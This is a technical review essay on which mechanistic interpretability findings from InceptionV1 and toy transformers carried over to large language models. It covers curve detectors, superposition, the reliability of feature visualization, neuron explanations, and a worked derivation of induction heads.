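# From Vision Networks and Toy Transformers to Frontier Language Models: Which Interpretability Findings Carried Over

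## The original claims and what it means for them to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it computes its outputs. The field is needed because nobody writes the network's algorithm. Developers choose an architecture, data and a training procedure, and training then sets the millions or billions of weights (connection strengths) that determine what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces such efforts back to small networks of the 1980s, but it dates the modern field to a series of essays on image-recognition networks that ended with a research programme called "Circuits".

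Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and then Anthropic examined a handful of networks that were small or simple enough to study piece by piece, and drew general claims from them. Today's language models are far larger, and they differ in design from the image network where the work began. Evidence is therefore needed to determine which of the claims hold for these models, and that involves several separate questions.

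### Three claims from 2020

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims about neural networks, which they called "deliberately speculative":

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
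- Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. (This is the universality claim.)

Olah and his co-authors modeled their claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two survive in cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and his co-authors thought a strong statement was worth making even at the risk of being wrong. They also meant the claims partly as advice to treat features and circuits as the things to study and see how far that approach goes.

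"Zoom In" is least certain about universality. It calls its evidence anecdotal, since only a couple of simple visual features had turned up in several image networks. It says circuits research could survive if this claim were false, though not if the other two were, but that universality would greatly affect how the research is done. If the claim held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". The paper also describes a middle case, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned from scratch.

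### Neurons, features, circuits

A neuron is one unit of a network layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1, the sum is 5 and the neuron outputs 5. With the same inputs and weights 1 and −4, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs 0. A neuron's output is called its activation on that input. The activations of a layer are the coordinates of a point, so a layer of 1,000 neurons gives every input a location in a 1,000-dimensional "activation space".

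A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a photograph containing a floppy ear or a sentence being in French. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons output 3 and 4, the feature has strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, although neither neuron represents French by itself. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis. Word embeddings, which assign each word a vector, provide a familiar example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as though one direction encoded gender.

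Researchers have never quite agreed on what a feature is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively favoured one, under which a feature is roughly a property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. Barez and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a feature is any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. That structure could be a curved surface, so evidence that features are not directions may not count against the claim that networks have features.

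Polysemantic neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, the image network of the 2020 work, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relations. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. But a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, as the online post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues. Two features could lie along the two diagonals of a two-neuron layer, at right angles to each other. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though the layer has enough dimensions to represent them without overlap.

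In the 2020 definition, a circuit is a part of the network's computation made up of features and the weights between them. For example, a car detector in InceptionV1 uses a window detector for the upper part of its field of view and a wheel detector for the lower part. The term has since come to cover two kinds of result that are not interchangeable. Barez and colleagues distinguish searching for a minimal set of components sufficient to reproduce a behaviour over a whole dataset from tracing how features interact on one input.

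Ablating a component means removing its contribution, by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and seeing what the model loses. If someone zeroes a supposed car neuron and the network still labels cars as well as before, either the neuron was not needed for that or something else compensated. Patching, a gentler method, replaces a component's activation with the value it had on a different input, which tests whether that component carries the difference between the two inputs.

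### How a transformer works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which predict the next piece of a text from what came before. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In these models, a less common word such as "Ralph" was one token after a space but was split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph.

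The model turns each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each token position has its own sum, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. If h is the stream before a layer, attention changes it to h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP then changes it to h′ + MLP(h′). (These formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Since each step is an addition, the final stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the components, and researchers can examine what each one added.

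Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head scores the current position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current token's stream. One set of matrices determines where the head attends and another determines what it moves, so researchers can examine the two separately. For example, at the token "R", a head that specialises in split words might attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability that the next token is "alph".

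MLP layers work on each position separately. They multiply the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, apply a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiply by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The entries in the longer list are called the language model's neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Even without any layers, the model can learn some patterns, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Later models change parts of this design. Meta's Llama 3 lets groups of heads share some of their matrices, and DeepSeek-V3 runs only some of its MLP blocks for each token.

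Whether it makes sense to inspect individual coordinates depends on the part of the transformer. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if the point is first rotated by 45 degrees onto the positive horizontal axis, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning a coordinate system that the architecture singles out. The residual stream has no such function acting on it. Layers read from it and write to it only through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix to compensate without changing what the model computes. In theory, then, the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning.

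Trained models do not quite match the theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values. The stream's values were far from the bell curve that theory predicts, but followed it after a random rotation. The researchers ruled out layer normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam is a plausible cause. Rotating a network's parameters before training and reversing the rotation afterwards does not change the model that plain gradient descent produces, but it does change the one that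 Adam produces. The extreme coordinates may also have a function, since *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) reports that in a set of modern models they generally serve to predict common tokens.

### The starting models, and where the claims went next

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so each "neuron" is one detector applied across the whole image. Olah's group spent thousands of hours studying its neurons and the connections between them.

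The attention-only transformers that Anthropic's researchers studied in 2021 had at most two layers and no MLP layers, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, had 96 layers, each with both attention and an MLP. The researchers removed the MLP layers partly because they had made so little progress in understanding them. The simplified models could be multiplied out by hand, and studying them led the researchers to the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

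The toy networks of 2022 were trained on synthetic data rather than pictures or text. In a typical case, the experimenters invented 20 "features", each of them zero most of the time, and trained a tiny network to compress them into 5 dimensions and then recover them. Because the experimenters had created the data themselves, they knew what the features were.

Researchers then took the claims to language models of every size. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, became a standard model to study because anyone can download it. The Pythia models, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, come with snapshots from throughout training and, for the smaller sizes, with several copies trained from different random starting points. Open models with tens of billions of parameters followed, and then companies' frontier models. The weights of these frontier models are mostly private, so much of what is known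 about their internals comes from the developers' own staff. The models studied are hardly a representative sample. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that commercial and research interests determine which models exist, and that a circuit in GPT-2 is strictly a fact about one architecture with one set of starting weights and one training set.

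### Four questions inside one

"Did it carry over?" can mean at least four things.

A finding can carry over in the sense that the same phenomenon occurs in the large model. To test this, researchers look for heads, neurons or directions that meet the same functional description, wherever they are in the model. Trott regards this match in function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same.

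Two models can do the same thing through different mechanisms. Besides function, Trott lists four ways in which mechanisms can match: their components may appear at the same point in training, sit at similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. He tested the first two on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine copies each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at nearly the same time in all of them, after roughly 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), but their depth differed, and in the smallest model the layer varied from copy to copy. Trott measured where the heads attend and not what they contribute to predictions, so even the conclusion that they share a function is provisional. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, where models converge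 on the same algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge too.

Whether a finding carries over also depends on whether it explains as much of the larger model's behaviour. In one of the one-layer models studied in 2021, ten of the twelve attention heads mostly copied tokens. A model with 96 layers could contain heads that copy just as well but account for very little of what it does. Elhage and colleagues expected a limit of this kind. They estimated that their approach could cover less than a third of a normal transformer's parameters, because it could not explain MLP layers and many attention heads interact with those layers.

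Whether a finding carries over is a separate question from whether the method that produced it still works. Features might be just as real in a large language model as in InceptionV1, while the original technique of reading neurons one at a time reveals little because the neurons are polysemantic. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that individual attention heads have the same problem. They divide reverse engineering into three steps (break the network into parts, describe what the parts do, test the description), and a method can fail at any of them. Sometimes a tool can be transferred directly from one model to another. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) describes using a learned linear map to transfer directions found in one language model to another. Across five model families of 1 to 72 billion parameters, the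 transferred directions worked about as well as the second model's own, provided the data used to fit the map covered the inputs the tool was meant for.

Trott argues that even if automated tools can find the circuits in each new model from scratch, researchers still need a way to say how models are alike and how they differ. Otherwise they would have only separate descriptions of each model. That seems right for the science. Comparison with older models matters less to someone who has to check a particular model before release, but only if the tools are reliable and don't take too many resources to run each time.

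The evidence comes in four main kinds, which support different conclusions. A derivation works from the equations of an architecture, so its result holds for every network with those equations, but it leaves open which of the permitted solutions training will produce, as the extreme coordinates in the residual stream illustrate. Observation shows what a component responds to on the inputs examined. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, but conceded that these did not fully exclude a rare second trigger. An ablation can show that the output depends on a component for the inputs tested, but not what the component computes. If the output doesn't change, the component may still matter, because other components can compensate. A toy experiment can prove that something is possible and map the conditions for it, because the experimenter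 knows the right answer in advance. It doesn't show how often those conditions hold in a trained language model, and Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own toy results that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

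## Inspecting single neurons, in InceptionV1 and in language models

InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough that the Circuits series in the online journal Distill proposed going through them one at a time to work out what each one does and how it connects to the others. Researchers could examine a neuron mainly by generating an image that activates it, collecting the photographs that activate it most, or reading the weights that connect it to neurons in neighbouring layers.

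### Generated images, photographs and weights

Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a neuron. The researcher starts with random noise and computes, for every pixel, how much the neuron's activation would change if that pixel changed slightly. They then adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat. If x is the image, a(x) the activation and η a small step size, each step replaces x with x + η∇a(x).

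Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization* that this simple version doesn't work because it produces noisy patterns that activate the neuron strongly but look like nothing in a real photograph. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes build up. A stronger remedy is to add a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This makes the pictures much more realistic, but it is harder to tell what came from the neuron and what from the second model.

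Photographs are easier to collect than optimised images, but they contain things that tend to occur together. Many of the photographs that most activate one of InceptionV1's curve neurons show clocks, so someone could mistake it for a clock detector. An optimised image contains mostly what raised the activation, but optimisation usually gives a single extreme example, while photographs show the range of things a neuron responds to. The optimised image for one neuron had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images and optimised them to differ from each other as well, some had no eyes. The photographs then confirmed that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture; one of them showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

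The weights between two neurons in neighbouring convolutional layers form a small grid, for example 5 by 5, with one number for each relative position. Researchers can draw this grid with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. The picture means little until the reader knows what the two neurons respond to, so *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) puts feature visualizations next to the grids. The paper compares this to naming the variables in a compiled program.

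The method leaves a lot out. Researchers generally looked at the largest weights, and Voss and her co-authors say they don't know how much the many small ones matter. Researchers also often multiplied the weights of successive layers together to skip the narrow layers in between, whose neurons are often polysemantic. This can give misleading results because it ignores the nonlinear steps. For example, some boundary detectors respond to fine texture on either side of an edge, but the two cases cancel when the weights are multiplied, so fine texture appears to have no effect.

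### Curve detectors

The most studied neurons are ten curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own preferred orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study them partly because artificial curves are easy to draw and partly because the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels. The study took months, although the researchers had expected it to take a week.

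Much of their evidence concerns a single neuron, 3b:379. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded variety. One of the researchers also sorted over 800 images by hand according to whether they contained a curve at the right orientation, without seeing the neuron's activations. When the neuron fired strongly, the image reliably contained such a curve.

However, the neuron fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and the weak cases are much less clear. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each case by how much it contributed to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found that many of the images labelled as unrelated did contain subtle curves. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the same researchers' interpretation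 of further visualizations, and the photographs alone would not confirm it.

Artificial drawings give cleaner evidence because the experimenter controls what is in them. Simple curves raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Colour and filling made little difference, while angles activated the neurons more strongly as the researchers rounded them into curves. One weakness was that barely perceptible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

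In another test, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one detector. As that detector's activation fell, the detector for the next orientation became active. This supports the idea that the ten neurons are rotated versions of the same detector.

The weights show that the network builds these detectors from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. In the grid of weights connecting an earlier detector to a mixed3b detector with the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve. The mixed3b neuron thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at the positions where they would form a longer curve. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same line, so they suppress the mixed3b neuron.

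The whole pattern of weights turns by 90 degrees when the detector does. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance, meaning that rotating the image has roughly the same effect as swapping the neurons around. They picked the four detectors in their example for their clean weights, so other pairs are messier. They also trained a new network with half of its neurons forced to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because they had not tried to tune it, but it still learned curve detectors and several other families resembling those in InceptionV1. They regard this as a successful prediction.

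Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes, as one would expect if the curve detectors represent curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. The handmade neurons responded much like the trained ones to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. This is probably the best evidence that the account is broadly right, although a match on drawn curves can't show that the trained neurons do nothing else.

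### Cars among the dog detectors

The car detector is in a later layer, mixed4c, and responds to windows above wheels. It also uses detectors for car bodies. So far this resembles the curve circuit, because interpretable neurons combine to form another interpretable neuron.

The car detector feeds into a number of neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs, and that layer has no comparable car neuron. Olah and colleagues found this surprising because the network had already separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again. They explained it by superposition, which works here as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

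A later layer could recover the car. Suppose a car raises each of four dog neurons by 1, while each kind of dog raises only its own neuron by 1. A neuron in the later layer adds the four values, subtracts 2, and applies a ReLU. It outputs 4 − 2 = 2 for a car and 0 for a single dog, because 1 − 2 is negative. If all four kinds of dog appear at once, it also outputs 2, wrongly indicating a car.

Polysemantic neurons make it harder to understand the network by inspecting one neuron at a time. The photographs that most activate such a neuron may all show dogs, so a researcher can easily miss its role in recognising cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which applies sparse autoencoders to the same network, calls uninterpretable polysemantic neurons a roadblock for the original project.

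### How reliable are the vision tools?

Olah's group judged from long experience that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, was understandable. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a related test with outside participants, collecting more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units sampled from nine image classifiers. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

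Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were photographs, and less often when they were feature visualizations. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and the training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. Scale didn't help, though there was reason to hope it would, since a larger network has more room to give each feature its own unit. The newest designs in the comparison, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower than GoogLeNet.

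Even the 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two photographs to choose between were from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance dropped dramatically when they made the task harder. The comparison using generated images may also favor GoogLeNet, because researchers had developed feature visualization mainly on that model, although Zimmermann's team adjusted the most important settings for each model. The comparison using photographs doesn't have this problem.

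In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether feature visualizations can be trusted. They first built a circuit that makes them misleading. Optimised images look so different from photographs that a small classifier can tell them apart with 99.49% accuracy. The researchers added such a classifier to InceptionV1, along with two gates that pass on the original neuron's output when the input is a photograph, and the output of another unit of the researchers' choice when it is an image under optimisation. They could make a neuron's visualization show the Mona Lisa while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly identical visualizations with no loss of accuracy.

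These attacks matter most to someone auditing a network that another party supplied. Nobody had tampered with InceptionV1, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined the ordinary version. They compared its activations for photographs of a class, such as crocodiles, with its activations for the image optimised for that class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the two differed about as much as activations for photographs of different classes. The network therefore classifies the optimised image correctly, but largely through different processing from what it uses for photographs.

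This test used neurons in the final layer, so it doesn't directly undermine the work on curve detectors, where photographs and drawings agreed with the optimised images. The researchers also found that 156 channels in ResNet-50 never activated on any training image, even though such channels have normal-looking visualisations. InceptionV1 had no silent channels, so this problem largely doesn't apply to it.

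Geirhos and his co-authors also proved a more general limit. Suppose a neuron's activation lies between 0 and 1, and we know only which images give the highest and lowest values. Many functions share those extremes but differ everywhere in between, so no method of predicting the activation can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing 0.5. The proof covers neural networks in general, but it only limits what can be guaranteed, and a typical trained neuron may be far easier to predict than the worst case. The researchers say they don't consider feature visualization a dead end. It seems reasonable to use it to form hypotheses, as long as they are tested against other evidence, as in the curve work.

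### What transformers change

InceptionV1 was a good place to start inspecting single neurons because its input can change by tiny amounts, its connections have a spatial layout that people can look at, and many of its neurons respond mainly to one thing. Transformers lack the first two properties, and the third is much less well established for them.

Text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually, unlike the pixels of an image. Researchers can use a gradient to move a token's vector slightly, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) worked around this by borrowing a technique from research on adversarial attacks. Since the algorithm can't simply follow the gradient, it uses gradients to suggest token swaps, tests them, and keeps the prompts with the best trade-offs between activating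 a chosen neuron and reading fluently. Without the fluency requirement, which serves the same purpose as smoothing in images, the search tends to end in gibberish. The method also works for directions other than single neurons.

The connections are a bigger obstacle. In InceptionV1, researchers could usually explain a neuron in terms of the layer just before it. In a transformer, an MLP neuron adds a vector u, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, where neurons in any later layer can read it. Leaving aside layer normalisation, its direct connection to a later neuron with input weights v has strength u·v, the dot product of the two vectors. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, so a neuron in the first layer has direct connections to 47 × 6,400 = 300,800 later neurons. Each connection is a single number, so there is no grid of weights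 to draw. The neuron can also act indirectly, through attention heads that carry information to other positions in the text.

### Neurons in language models

Researchers had found interpretable neurons in text models before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 on recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time. Researchers inspected neurons manually and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

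*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this kind of inspection can mislead. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018, mainly for analysing text. The researchers collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons from several datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. A neuron's top sentences within one dataset often had an obvious theme, but the theme could be quite different in another dataset.

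The researchers traced the effect partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of English, and partly to the geometry of BERT's representations, where similar sentences lie close together. For example, suppose a neuron's top sentences from a collection of news are all about football, merely because football reports happen to lie furthest along that neuron's direction. A reader would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects football. Linear combinations of neurons produced the same illusion, so choosing different directions isn't enough to avoid it. The obvious safeguard is to test an interpretation on several datasets. The artificial drawings served a similar purpose for the curve detectors.

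Researchers can also change the model to make its neurons easier to interpret. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with x · softmax(x), which multiplies each neuron's value by its share of a softmax over the whole layer. A large value then suppresses the others. For example, inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1 become about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. This penalizes spreading a feature over many neurons. In blinded comparisons, evaluators read text that activated a neuron and judged whether they could quickly find a plausible interpretation. They could for about 60% of neurons in the modified models, compared with about 35% in the standard ones.

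The new function hurt performance, however, so the researchers added a layer normalisation step after it to recover the loss. That step can also restore features spread across several neurons. For example, the function shrinks inputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0 to about 0.37, 0.37, 0 and 0. Normalisation then subtracts the average and rescales the result to 1, 1, −1 and −1, which returns the pattern shared between the first two neurons to full strength. Elhage et al. acknowledged that their change might make some features more readable while hiding others more deeply. The percentages also measure only whether someone could find a plausible interpretation at a glance, which is the kind of judgement that the BERT study calls into question.

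In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried to replace quick human judgement with a score. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, received texts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score measures how closely the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. The researchers applied this procedure to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL.

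Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The great majority of explanations scored poorly. A neuron with a low score may still have a simple meaning that GPT-4 failed to find or to make good predictions from. But explanations written by human contractors also scored poorly in absolute terms, which suggests that the explainer wasn't the only problem.

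A high score also didn't guarantee a good explanation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the method's highest-confidence explanations. They found high error rates, with neurons not firing on text that fitted the description or firing on text that didn't. When they intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons carried the described concept in the model's computation.

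These results apply to short English descriptions of individual neurons in older models. They don't rule out neurons as a basis for analysing what a model computes, and in 2026 researchers returned to neurons to trace circuits.

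## Deriving the induction head in attention-only transformers

Attention-only transformers have no MLP neurons, so they avoid the problem of unreadable neurons. Most of what remains is matrix multiplication, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues used this to work out directly from the weights what such models compute. To keep the equations short, they left out layer normalisation and the constants that layers normally add.

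### One head, two circuits

Each attention head has four learned matrices: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. To score position j from position i, the head takes the dot product of a query, Qxᵢ, and a key, Kxⱼ:

score(i, j) = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ

A softmax turns the scores for position i into attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one. The head then adds the following to the stream at position i:

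Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(OV)xⱼ

Q and K only appear as the product QᵀK, and O and V only as the product OV. QᵀK is the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends. OV is the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. Real models keep the four matrices separate because multiplying them out would make the computation far slower.

Most of the 2021 models had 12 heads per layer, each working with 64 dimensions, and a residual stream of 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions. Both products are therefore 768 by 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64, so a head uses only a small part of the stream. Two heads can easily use different parts and not interact.

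### Models with no layers or one layer

Let E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and U the unembedding. If t is a list of zeros with a 1 for the current token, a model without layers computes

logits = UEt

UE is a table with one entry for every pair of current token and possible next token. It uses no information from earlier positions, so training can at best make it approximate how often each token follows the current one.

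One attention layer adds a term for each head:

logits at i = UEtᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ(UOʰVʰE)tⱼ

The attention weights are computed from the scores tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ. Each head can therefore be described by two tables over pairs of tokens, one for attention and one for the effect on the prediction. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has around 2.5 billion entries.

Together the tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "source … current → next". For example, one head attended from "K" back to "Israel" and raised the probability of "nes", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament. The split into two tables also causes errors. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The information it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on the current token, so it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep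 … at". Elhage and his co-authors often found such errors in the weights.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used the eigenvalues of the OV tables to find that ten of twelve heads in one model mostly copied tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but the copying heads had largely positive ones. This shows copying only on average, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it reads.

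Elhage et al. likened their understanding of the one-layer model to that of a giant linear regression. No algorithm is left to discover, but there are too many entries for anyone to keep in mind.

### What a second layer adds

In a one-layer model, the attention score between two positions depends only on the two positions and the tokens at them. It can't depend on the token just before the source position, so a head can't pick out "the position after the last A".

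A second-layer head reads a stream that the first layer has already changed. The change can affect its queries, its keys or its values, and Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. The simplest way to build an induction head uses K-composition. Write eⱼ for the embedding of the token at position j, and suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous position. Ignoring the other heads, the stream at j becomes

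xⱼ = eⱼ + O₁V₁eⱼ₋₁

The second-layer head's score from i to j then contains the term

eᵢᵀ(Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁)eⱼ₋₁

This compares the current token with the token *before* position j. If the matrix in brackets gives high values when the two tokens match, the head attends to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. If O₂V₂ also copies, the head raises the probability of the token it finds there, which makes it an induction head.

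### The sequence A B C A B

Suppose a model has three ordinary tokens, A, B and C, and a six-dimensional residual stream. The first three dimensions hold the current token, with A = (1,0,0), B = (0,1,0) and C = (0,0,1). The other three start at zero. A start token, all zeros, comes before the text.

The previous-token head copies the first three numbers at each position into the last three numbers of the next position. The induction head then uses 5 times the current token as its query and the stored previous token as its key. At position 4, the second A, the query is (5,0,0). Position 5 comes later, so the head cannot attend to it.

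| Position | Token | Current token | Previous token | Score from position 4 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | (1,0,0) | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | (0,1,0) | (1,0,0) | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | (0,0,1) | (0,1,0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | (1,0,0) | (0,0,1) | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention weight on position 2 is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) = 148.4 / 152.4, or about 0.974. The head copies the current-token part of each position in proportion to its attention weight, which gives roughly 0.013 for A, 0.974 for B and 0.007 for C. If the OV circuit multiplies this by 4, B's logit rises by 3.9 and the others hardly change. If A, B and C started out equally likely, the probability of B, the correct next token, rises from a third to about 96%.

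At position 5 the query is (0,5,0). It matches position 3, where the stored previous token is B, so the head predicts C. This procedure doesn't depend on what A, B and C mean. Elhage and colleagues tested this on their trained two-layer model by giving it random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about which words usually go together couldn't help.

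The weights also fit the theory. In the trained model's induction heads, both the matching matrix and the copying matrix had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. The paper first reported that K-composition involved only one first-layer head, but the researchers later found a bug in the code behind the diagram showing this. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so these two can probably match more than one token of context.

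The online walkthrough *Induction heads* describes another way to build an induction head. At the second A, a first-layer head attends to the first A and copies its position number, 1. A second-layer head uses that number in its query to attend to position 2. This is Q-composition, and it seems to form less easily. It also requires position information that heads can copy from the residual stream. The 2021 models added position information only when computing queries and keys, so they could not use this method unless they recomputed the positions.

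### Path expansion

The one-layer equation is a sum of routes from the input tokens to the logits, with one route that skips the attention layer and one through each head. The same expansion works for deeper models if a researcher runs the model once, records every attention weight, and treats those weights as constants. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and the product of the layers expands like (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab.

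At each layer a path either goes through one of H heads or skips the layer, so L layers give (1 + H)^L paths. Two layers of twelve heads each give 13² = 169 paths: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through two heads. Elhage and colleagues call the two-head combinations virtual attention heads. For example, two previous-token heads in a row move information forward two positions.

Virtual heads mattered little in the two-layer model. The researchers tested this by running the model repeatedly with its recorded attention patterns held fixed, limiting how many heads a path could pass through. Allowing two-head paths reduced the model's error only slightly, so the other 25 paths accounted for nearly all of the reduction in error. The researchers expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

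A model with GPT-3's 96 layers and 96 heads per layer has 97⁹⁶ paths, or about 5 × 10¹⁹⁰. About 42 million of these go through at most two heads, and each path has its own table of 2.5 billion entries. Path expansion is still exact for such a model if it has only attention layers, but there are too many paths to read, so researchers need another way to find the ones that matter.

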